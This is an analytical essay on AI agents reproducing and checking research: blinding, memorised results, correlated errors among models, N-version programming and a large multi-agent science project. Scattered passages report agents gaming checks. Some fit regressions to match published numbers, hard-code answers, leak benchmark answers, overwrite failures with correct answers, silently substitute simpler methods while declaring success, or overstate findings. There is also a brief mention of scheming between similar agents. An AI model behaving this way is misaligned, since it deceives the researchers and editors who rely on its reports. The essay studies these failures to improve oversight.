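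The other explanation is that the human analysts had more freedom. SCORE let them choose their own analyses, while the agent was instructed to use the paper's methods section as a guide. People who deliberately try something different will end up further from the original. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agent came about as close to the original effect sizes when it had no methods section to follow. The human analysts had the full paper, so they also knew the published answer.

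The correlation of 0.11 is uncertain. With 82 studies, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.32, and a few extreme human estimates may have lowered it. Holtdirk and colleagues used the agent's effect sizes to predict the original ones, with a slope of 0.96, and the human ones, with a slope of 0.53. In a simple regression, the slope divided by the correlation is the ratio of the outcome's standard deviation to the predictor's. The original effect sizes therefore varied 0.96 / 0.46 = 2.1 times as much as the agent's, and the human ones 0.53 / 0.11 = 4.8 times as much. This means the human effect sizes varied more than twice as much as the originals, which would not normally happen with averages of several analysts' results. The share of effect sizes within 0.20 of the original is less sensitive to extreme values, and the agent and the human analysts do equally well on it.

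Conventional choices and the analysts' freedom could therefore account for most of the difference in effect sizes. The difference in conclusions, 95% versus 83%, is harder to interpret because the agent always knew the direction of the claim. A better test would have the agent determine how two variables are related without telling it what the paper found.

### What models remember

A model that isn't given a paper may still remember it from training. Holtdirk and colleagues tested for this by giving Claude the reference and the claim for each study, without the data, and asking what it remembered. Claude reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published value.

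This makes it unlikely that the model had memorised exact statistics. But because the prompt told it not to guess, the model might not have reported a vague memory that could still steer an analysis. A model might also recognise a coefficient it cannot recite when one version of a regression produces it. Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that earlier exposure to a study could help a model write suitable code even if it can't recall the result.

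Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to identify papers from the anonymised data and code. Claude Code named the title, authors, journal and year correctly for six of the 54 papers, and Codex did so for none. The agents did about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on earlier ones. Claude Code scored 96.2% on the later papers and 93.3% on the earlier ones, while Codex scored 62.5% and 62.9%.

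These tests are reassuring about re-running, where the code produces the answer and the agent does not need to remember it. They are less reassuring about re-implementation and reanalysis, where the agent has to fill gaps and a half-remembered result could influence its choices. An agent can also remember a finding without being able to name the paper, and in ordinary use it would not need to name it, because the package usually includes the title.

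Another experiment used 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, an older benchmark whose packages come with a working software environment. Both agents scored 100% when they could see the titles and authors' names. After the researchers removed these, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues infer that the original scores partly measured how well agents could retrieve the answers.

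That may be right for Claude Code, which still ran nearly all the code but gave more wrong answers. It is less convincing for Codex, because most of its lost points came from tasks on which it produced no result, whose share rose from zero to 16.7%. Renaming files and folders might have broken some of the scripts, which would lower the score even if the agent had never seen the papers.

### Blinding and its price

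The obvious remedy is blinding, which means withholding the published results until the replicator has submitted its own. One way is to give agents blank tables to fill in, as Kohler and colleagues did. However, the paper and the original code stayed on the same machine, outside the folder in which the agent was allowed to work. An agent could still break the rules, so besides running their audits, the researchers inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which they found a leak. A machine with no copy of the paper and no internet connection would be safer, but someone would have to install the necessary software in advance.

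An audit for hard-coded numbers does not catch an agent that tries 50 regressions and submits the one that matches, because the agent did compute that number. To catch this, the checker needs a log of every analysis the agent ran. Alternatively, the agent can commit to a single analysis before it sees any estimates. It should also fix in advance the rule that turns estimates into a verdict, so that a simple program can apply it. With such a rule, Claude Code could not have changed its verdicts on immigration while its estimates stayed the same.

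The request should also be neutral, for example "report what this code produces" instead of "verify that these results reproduce". Mild departures from neutrality may not matter much. Holtdirk and colleagues also ran their test with one prompt that told the agent to expect the claim to hold up and another that told it to be sceptical, though both still asked for one fair analysis. Agreement with the original conclusions was 82% with the first prompt, 77% with the second and 80% with the neutral prompt.

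Strongly sceptical instructions can lead a model to cast doubt on sound results. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model fixed tables of results and varied only the request. One table showed a clear, genuine effect. When the request was neutral, the model described the effect correctly in all 30 responses. When the request was to be as "brutally critical as possible", 29 of the 30 responses cast unjustified doubt on it, according to an AI judge that had the correct interpretation. This was partly because the prompt told the model to focus only on weaknesses. But a journal that tells an agent to attack a paper, hoping to correct for its tendency to agree, would get false alarms instead.

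Memory is least of a problem for new manuscripts, since a model cannot have trained on a result that did not yet exist. This favours checking papers at submission over auditing older literature, as long as no early version of the paper was already online. Researchers can also estimate how much memory matters by comparing a model's results on papers from before and after its training cutoff. Kohler and colleagues set up this comparison with five papers from each period, but a sample that small could reveal only a large difference.

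Blinding removes useful context along with the answer. Codex left 17.8% of tasks unanswered without the paper and 12.2% with it. In the immigration study, with only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and significance right for 69% of the 72 coefficients and Codex for 78%. Both exceeded 91% once they had the details of the statistical model and the results. That improvement reflects both helpful context and leakage, although Claude Code still matched fewer than 1% of the exact values, so it was evidently not copying numbers. With the original code, both agents matched the numbers apart from the misprinted star. The code showed, for example, that an income of 999,996 meant the person had not answered.

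A blinded checker can still have the code and the model, and so can keep much of this context. Separating the context from the results is hard because findings appear throughout a paper, and a description of the hypothesis usually reveals the expected direction. Removing too much can also make a replication fail, as happened in some of Kohler and colleagues' replications when the extracted methods left out something the agent needed.

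A blinded agent also can't compare the paper's text with its tables, so it would miss a mistake like the 66% figure in the misinformation study. Working in two stages solves this problem. The first agent submits its result without seeing the published one, and a program compares them. A second agent then opens the paper to look for the cause of any mismatch and to check the text. If a match appears only at the second stage, a person should look at how the second agent got it, because that agent had access to the published result and could have worked toward it.

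Journals could measure how much leakage remains by planting tests among the real papers. They might remove a data file from a package, or change a number in the agent's copy of the paper, and count how often the agent reports the number it has read. SocSci-Repro-Bench revealed the problem with ten tasks, but a journal would need many more to estimate how often it happens.

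## Errors shared by the replicator and the original

Blinding stops a replicator from copying the published answer, but the replicator and the original researcher can still make a shared error, which is a mistake that both make for a common reason. In the home-working study, the original researcher and a blinded agent could both overlook the codebook's explanation of the 11s and report a difference of 0.40.

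A replicator can make the same errors as the original for many reasons. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the same textbooks and bad advice on programming forums. They follow the same conventions, such as dropping incomplete rows, and use the same software libraries, whose default settings determine parts of the analysis that nobody thinks about. The original and the replicator usually work from one data file, so any fault in the file affects both. They may also misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, because the wrong reading is the more natural one.

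### The cost of correlated errors

Suppose a claim is either true or false, and the original and the replicator each reach the wrong verdict with probability *e*. Score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score then has variance e(1 − e), and the covariance of the two scores is the probability that both are wrong minus e². The correlation *r* between the errors is the covariance divided by the variance, so

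P(both wrong) = e² + r·e(1 − e)

By the same reasoning, both are right with probability (1 − e)² + r·e(1 − e).

Suppose a claim was as likely to be true as false before anyone studied it, and each report on it has a probability *e* of 0.1 of being wrong. One report that the claim is true gives 90% confidence. If the errors of two reports are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so a second report that agrees with the first raises confidence to 81/82, or 98.8%. If the errors correlate at 0.5, both are right 85.5% of the time and both wrong 5.5% of the time, so agreement raises confidence to only 94.0%.

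| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Confidence when both agree | Original's errors that the replicator exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 96.2% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94.0% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 91.9% | 23% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

The last column is (1 − e)(1 − r). A replicator that is right 90% of the time can therefore miss more than half of the original's errors, and a journal that tested only the replicator's accuracy would not detect this.

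Correlation between the original's errors and the replicator's increases the rate of shared errors by a larger factor when both are accurate. If each errs on 1% of results, both err on the same result once in 10,000 results when their errors are independent, and about once in 200 when the correlation is 0.5.

The calculation is too pessimistic for numerical results because, as with re-implementation, unrelated bugs rarely produce the same wrong coefficient. The danger for these results depends on how often the replicator and the original make the same mistake. For example, two programs that both include the 11s in an average will agree to the last decimal place.

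### How many checks a panel is worth

An obvious response is to add more replicators. If *k* checks have errors with the same variance σ² and every pair correlates at *r*, the average of their errors has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of *n* independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checks:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5 between checks, two checks are worth 1.33 independent ones and ten are worth 1.82. As the journal adds more checks, the equivalent number of independent checks approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so in this case it never reaches 2.

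*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine language models from seven families. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. The nine were worth 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges on two similar tasks, and 1.99 on a task that involved choosing the better of two responses.

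The majority vote of the panel's nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

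Kohli computed the effective number and also compared the panel's votes with a simulation, and a journal would need to do something similar. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula describes averaged errors, and a majority vote is not an average. Suppose three checkers are each wrong 10% of the time, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5. The formula counts them as 1.5 independent checks. If the third checker is wrong whenever the other two are, whichever two those are, the majority is wrong 5.5% of the time. The same correlations are possible when it is usually exactly two checkers who are wrong together, outvoting the one who is right. The majority can then be wrong 14.5% of the time, more often than a single checker.

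Other panels have done somewhat better than Kohli's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models are worth 3.51 independent judges. In one comparison, treating 1,000 votes from the ten models as independent gave a result just past the usual threshold for statistical significance (z = 2.03), but allowing for the overlap between models brought it below the threshold (z = 1.52). Readers could easily make the same mistake with a report that "ten out of ten agents confirmed the result" by counting the agents as ten independent checks.

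Repeated runs of one model add even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly, and combined the answers of up to 30 copies of each model. For the median model, combining 30 copies gave an error 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If each model's answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The answers were instead scattered around a wrong value, and averaging removes only the scatter. Letting the copies debate for three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left the shared part of the error almost unchanged.

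These were small models working without data or tools. Replicating agents' results vary more, and in Kohler and colleagues' re-implementations the same agent often produced quite different estimates on different runs. Repeated runs help with this instability. But when five copies of an agent all get 0.05 in the home-working study, they may all have misread the paper in the same way.

### Models that agree on wrong answers

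*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether different models make the same mistakes. It used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other, Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong answers at random. In the 349-model collection it was 42%, compared with 13%.

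More accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy do so about 60% of the time, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time. Being from the same company raises the rate by only two percentage points.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers make some wrong answers tempting. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures, because two models that both give the right answer would count as agreeing on a wrong one. This would affect accurate models most, so it could account for part of the trend.

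Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance, so simple agreement makes good models look similar. The paper's measure subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone, counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Across 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

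Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. The preference for similar models remained after they adjusted for accuracy. An AI replicator that judges whether its own results match those of an AI-written paper could be lenient for the same reason.

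Part of any such correlation comes from difficulty. If some questions are hard for every model, errors will be concentrated on those questions even when the models err independently on each one. Xin (2026) discusses this problem in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, a study of software that marks maths answers. One model answered each question eight times, and the software's marking errors on the eight answers correlated at 0.53, so the eight marks were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. The software had trouble with some formats, such as fractions and square roots, and answers to the same question tend to share a format. They also share the question's difficulty, and Xin did not try to separate the two effects.

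An editor who sees two agents agree doesn't know whether the paper is hard, so their agreement is weaker evidence whatever causes the shared errors. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because using a new model doesn't make a hard paper easier. In Kohli's main task, difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall when the sentence pairs were sorted into three levels, and 14% when they were sorted into ten.

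These studies all measure question answering, estimation or grading, so their figures should not be applied unchanged to replication. A replicator can run its code, look at the data and notice that a satisfaction score of 11 is impossible on a scale from 0 to 10. It also has far more ways to be wrong than a model choosing among four options, so accidental agreement is rarer. The link between accuracy and similarity is more likely than the figures to carry over. As models improve, they stop making their individual mistakes, and the mistakes that remain may be ones that almost any reader of the same material would make.

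### Programs that fail together

Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied a problem much closer to re-implementation. In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write a program from the same specification. Every version runs on each input, and the system uses the majority output. The method was meant for systems such as aircraft controls, and its promise of very high reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

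In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

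Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the specification required. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson had already cleared up the specification's ambiguities after an earlier experiment, so they blamed these faults on the programmers'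 understanding of geometry and numerical methods.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. They called the student programmers' work casual and the testing inadequate, and said that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, says such a process includes formal rules for keeping teams isolated and explicit requirements for diversity. The critics also pointed to their own study, in which they found only one identical pair among 82 faults that they removed before accepting the programs.

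Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group ran that test on 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that failures are independent. Knight and Leveson added that the critics' 64-page specification had prescribed the algorithms in such detail that the versions were hardly different designs.

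The reply is convincing on independence, but Knight and Leveson claimed to settle only that point and did not say that multiple versions were useless. Even a small correlation between the versions' failures can invalidate the safety case for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the reliability such systems need. A journal can tolerate far more error than an airline, so it can benefit from a second version that is only partly independent.

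### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those 48 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

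The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Most of the failures occurred because many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is enormous, although a much smaller one would cover them. Other failures came from comparing angles at limited precision, the same kind of error that four of the students had made 40 years earlier. People and models can therefore share errors too, at least when they work from the same document.

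Ron and colleagues counted how often two programs failed on the same inputs, and their counts show the effect of changing the tool or the language. The table covers the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

| Pairs of faulty programs | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same coding tool | 52 | 65% |
| Different coding tools | 158 | 55% |
| Same programming language | 64 | 63% |
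| Different programming languages | 146 | 55% |

Varying the tool or language helped a little, but most pairs of faulty programs still had identical failures. Which tool wrote the program mattered more. None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed on any input.

These figures also suggest how well replication might catch errors. If one of the 21 faulty programs were the original and another of the 48 programs, chosen at random, were the replicator, the two would fail on exactly the same inputs about 25% of the time, and comparing them would then probably reveal nothing. In the other 75% of cases, they would disagree on at least one of the million inputs. That is a useful check, but a real replication usually has one dataset, which is more like comparing two programs on a single input.

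Majority voting also reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single-program average comes from one program with 10,469 failures. Two better programs can outvote it, but voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group makes. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, close to the 429 failures of a program at the 95th percentile.

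### Changing the model, the formalism or the context

In Kohli's study, models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than models from different families (0.44 compared with 0.39). The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. A panel with the best model from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the full panel of nine was worth. Mixed panels like MoltJournal's nevertheless rely on using different families, which is the easiest way to seek independence.

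Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring little benefit. When two checkers have different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Changing the second checker may lower *r* but raise p₂. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open models on true and false claims, using classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

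Copies of one model used for replication may share unwanted dispositions as well as mistakes. Goel and colleagues mention scheming between similar agents as a possible result.

A more radical approach is to make the model express the same idea in two forms that it cannot easily translate into each other. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for formal specifications, which state in logic what a program should do. One task was to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of one model's 30 attempts at the specification, eight had the same mistake, which was to allow −1 even when such a position existed. Only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong specification.

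Dai and colleagues' software builds two small artificial languages for each task, both able to express the right specification but with different structures. The model writes the specification once in each language, and the software accepts it only if a logic solver proves that the two versions mean the same thing. This raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one test set and 42.9% on another, compared with the best alternative, such as voting. Dai and colleagues argue only that agreement between the two languages is less likely to reflect a shared mistake. The method also needs a solver that can prove two versions equivalent, and most statistical analyses have nothing comparable. Disagreement between the two versions sometimes comes from an ambiguity in the task, and finding such ambiguities in a paper's methods section would be useful.

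*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared using a different model as the reviewer with using fresh context, meaning a new session in which the reviewer does not see the conversation that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude's F1 score was 27.1% when it reviewed them in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that could be due to chance.

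One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. The errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 found overlapped by 41%, compared with 52% for two Claude sessions. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The records for Claude are also less reliable because Song kept none of its raw output.

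Even the mixed pair missed 43% of the planted errors. Asking models to reason more may not solve the problem either. When Kohli's judges wrote out their reasoning before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

### A different method, or a person

A different kind of check is more likely to avoid the original mistake than a new analyst using the same method and source document. In the home-working study, a ten-line script that lists every value outside the range from 0 to 10 would find the sixty 11s, no matter how many agents had included them in the average. The script is far less capable than any of the agents, but it does not depend on anyone's reading of the codebook.

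Knight and Leveson drew a similar lesson from hardware. Engineers who want two components to fail separately work out which causes could bring down both and change the designs to remove those causes, rather than relying on two separate designs to differ. A journal could do this for replication by listing the mistakes that agents commonly share, such as treating missing-value codes as data or accepting a library's default, and writing a test for each. The list would cover only known mistakes, so the journal would have to add new ones as people find them.

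Human checkers are not automatically independent. The students who wrote Knight and Leveson's programs were at two universities 3,000 miles apart, and every shared fault that the first analysis found involved programs from both. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that coincided with those of a student who had none.

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people is worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors people because the correct answer was whatever most people had said. It also favors them because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 for each pair of sentences, which removes any tendency for particular people to make the same mistakes.

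A person may still be a better checker of an AI system's results than another AI system, if the person's errors differ more from the original's. Suppose the original system's results are wrong 10% of the time. A second AI system that is also wrong 10% of the time, with errors that have a 0.5 correlation with the original's, would expose 45% of the original's errors. A person who is wrong 20% of the time, but whose errors have only a 0.1 correlation with the original's, would expose 68%. The person would also raise more false alarms, wrongly disputing 17% of all results compared with the second system's 4.5%.

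The 0.1 is an assumption. Holtdirk and colleagues found that agents' estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the original results and 0.11 with human reanalyses. These figures suggest that agents and people often make different choices, but they are correlations between estimates, not between errors. Any independence between the agent's errors and the person's would shrink if the person read the agent's report before checking the work.

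A journal could measure the correlation between its replicator's errors and the originals' errors by running the replicator on papers with known errors. If the original and the replicator each get about 90% of results right, but the replicator exposes only 60% of the original's errors, the correlation is 1 − 0.6/0.9, or about 0.33. The journal would need to measure this separately for papers by people and papers by AI systems, because a replicator may share many more errors with one group than with the other.

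Gorbett and colleagues suggest a test that does not require known errors, in which two models are given a claim and its opposite on separate occasions. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. A journal could ask two agents whether home workers are more satisfied and, in a new session, whether they are less satisfied. But if both agents accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error, as it would with two agents that had both averaged in the 11s.

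## False claims that replicate

A replicator can be competent, blind to the published answer and free of the author's mistakes, and still confirm a false claim. A successful replication shows that a result is repeatable, meaning that the same procedure gives the same outcome again. It does not establish validity, which is whether the outcome supports the conclusion. If a study's design is flawed, a replication that uses the same design has the same flaw.

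The home-working study is an example of confounding, where a third factor influences both of the things a study relates. How contented people already were affects both who works from home and how they rate their jobs. A measure can also fail to capture the concept. If managers can read the survey forms, home workers might give high ratings to protect the arrangement, and the ratings would partly measure caution. Or a conclusion can be too broad for the data, for example if all 1,200 employees work for software companies in one city and the paper draws a conclusion about workers in general. In each case, a similar new survey would show much the same gap.

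Researchers can also mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of no effect. Suppose that home working raises satisfaction by 0.40, but the researcher surveys 120 people instead of 1,200. The standard error rises from 0.12 to about 0.38, and the chance of a statistically significant result is only 18%. If the researcher finds nothing significant and concludes that home working makes no difference, a second survey of 120 people will appear to confirm this 82% of the time. The confidence interval would reveal the mistake. An estimate of 0.15 would have a 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.89, which includes the true effect.

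Leaked test answers are a common fault in machine learning. The answers reach the model under study, not the replicator, through the model's prompt or training data. The model then scores well, and it scores just as well whenever someone repeats the test.

Developers sometimes describe a repeatability check as if it also established validity. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of Google's newer research system as "fully verified and reproducible". Its audit applies the same four tests as Google's audit of ScientistOne, and a paper could pass all four and still draw too broad a conclusion from its benchmark.

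Even when software has verified a proof, someone has to check that the verified statement matches the theorem in the paper. Torres points out a gap between the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the version that the proof-checking software verified, although the proof of that version is correct.

### A society of AI scientists

The largest study of how agents handle both questions is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors posted in November 2026. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 936 agents in 35 laboratories ran experiments for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. In most experiments, agents trained or examined open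 language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code.

The agents had some good scientific habits. Nearly a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own work before publishing it. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, so the agents did not report only successes. For 1.92 million of the numbers they reported, they also recorded which output file each one came from.

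Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved output, and reproduced every claim they tested. This is a weaker check than re-running the code because it takes for granted the experiment that produced the output.

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with an agent as editor and a panel of AI referees that read only the text of each paper. The journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees. At one point the panel stopped because its credits had run out, and the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between code and claim in all three:

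- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover
- a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

All three programs could produce the same impressive results on every re-run. The hard-coded success rate that FabScore exposed was a similar fault.

The editor warned the other agents, and 100 seconds later one of them audited its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Re-running the original experiment would have confirmed the higher figure. The experiment no longer gives good evidence for the method, although the method may still be useful.

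### Criticism from the text alone

The journal also tested its referees on 16 flawed drafts and the corrected version of each. They caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones. If an editor received equal numbers of each, only 11 of every 21 objections, or 52%, would concern a flawed draft. An objection would therefore barely help the editor distinguish flawed drafts from corrected ones.

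Maier explains that the corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and quotes the editor's conclusion that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". This is a failing in a referee, but a milder one than inventing problems, because a disclosed weakness can still be serious enough to mention.

The same kind of criticism became much more useful once someone tested it. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%).

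These figures count criticisms rather than papers, so a few weak papers with many critics could account for a large share of them. They also depend on whether each script was a fair test, because a badly designed script can make a sound result seem to fail. Still, recomputing the numbers in the audits never contradicted a headline finding, while about half of the major criticisms did when someone ran them as tests.

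Other evidence from the project counts against judging papers by their text. Maier reports that all 21 configurations of text-only AI judges failed a simple sanity check using text with scrambled words. Many of the agents also ran on the same model families, so they tended to miss the same problems.

One of the project's best-known findings also relies on judges that read only the text. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. This finding is based on the ratings of two Gemini models, which read 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints without seeing who wrote them. On a 10-point scale, they rated the agents' work 2.01 points higher for rigour and 2.08 higher for how well its claims fitted the evidence. The agents' overall lead came entirely from the first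 laboratory, which used a structured replication process; the other 34 did no better than the human authors. Because the models judged only the text, their ratings may partly measure how careful a paper sounds.

### Judging what a result means

Agents did worst at interpreting their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. The Journal of Agent Research flagged overstated claims in about three-quarters of its submissions. These findings are hard to reconcile with the high marks the Gemini models gave, unless the human preprints were even worse.

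Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The errors were real and possibly repeatable, but they had nothing to do with self-improvement.

The conclusions of some studies may also have been broader than their data supported. Ahmad and colleagues examined 125 studies by agents on continual learning, in which a model has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In most of them, the agents diagnosed a problem in a testbed they had built themselves. Another agent could repeat such a study exactly without finding out whether the problem occurs anywhere else.

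Maier concludes that agents reliably checked numbers against output and code against claims, but were much less reliable at judging what the numbers meant. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that supports part of this distinction. A team of agents attempted four machine learning papers and failed at three. The agents sometimes declared success despite obvious failure. When one long training run had completed only 1% of its steps, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. The new program could run without errors every time and still not test the original idea.

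The fourth paper argued that better-aligned models can defeat a method of detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It passed a code audit, three AI reviewers and a human reviewer at Agents4Science. The human reviewer and two of the AI reviewers noted that its scope was limited, partly because it tested only one variant of the detection method. The third AI reviewer, which gave the highest score, found no significant weaknesses. AI reviewers can therefore sometimes tell from the text that a conclusion may be too broad, which code checks would not reveal, but one paper is too little evidence to say how often.

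### Turning a judgement into a test

Some judgements about what the numbers mean can be turned into further checks, because they suggest an experiment that an agent could run. The table gives an example for each of the five faults.

| Fault | A test that could expose it | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked test answers | Repeat the experiment without the answers | What counts as a leak |
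| A measure that misses the concept | Compare it with a second measure | Which measure is closer to the concept |
| Confounding | Assign people to home working at random | Whether those who agree to take part are typical |
| A null result read as no effect | Compare the confidence interval with the smallest effect that matters | How small an effect can be and still matter |
| A conclusion wider than the data | Repeat the study in other companies or with other models | How wide a range the conclusion covers |

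Misread null results are the easiest to fix. If people agreed that a difference in satisfaction below 0.2 is too small to matter, a program could reject any claim of "no effect" unless the whole confidence interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, the home-working study would need about 1,660 employees to meet this standard. This rule could have caught many of the misread abstracts, but someone would first have had to choose a threshold for each topic.

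Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want tests like these to become standard. Under their proposal, an observational claim produced with an agent's help would count as incomplete until it came with the best available attempt to refute it. Authors would submit a runnable analysis, and reviewers would use agents to try to break its main claim. Researchers used to skip many of these attempts because they took time, but Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce analyses with almost no effort can produce refutations just as easily.

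In one example, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have less depression, and the other to find no association. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent found that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 0.045 points for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood (p = 0.0006). The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points for the same increase in vitamin D (p = 0.855).

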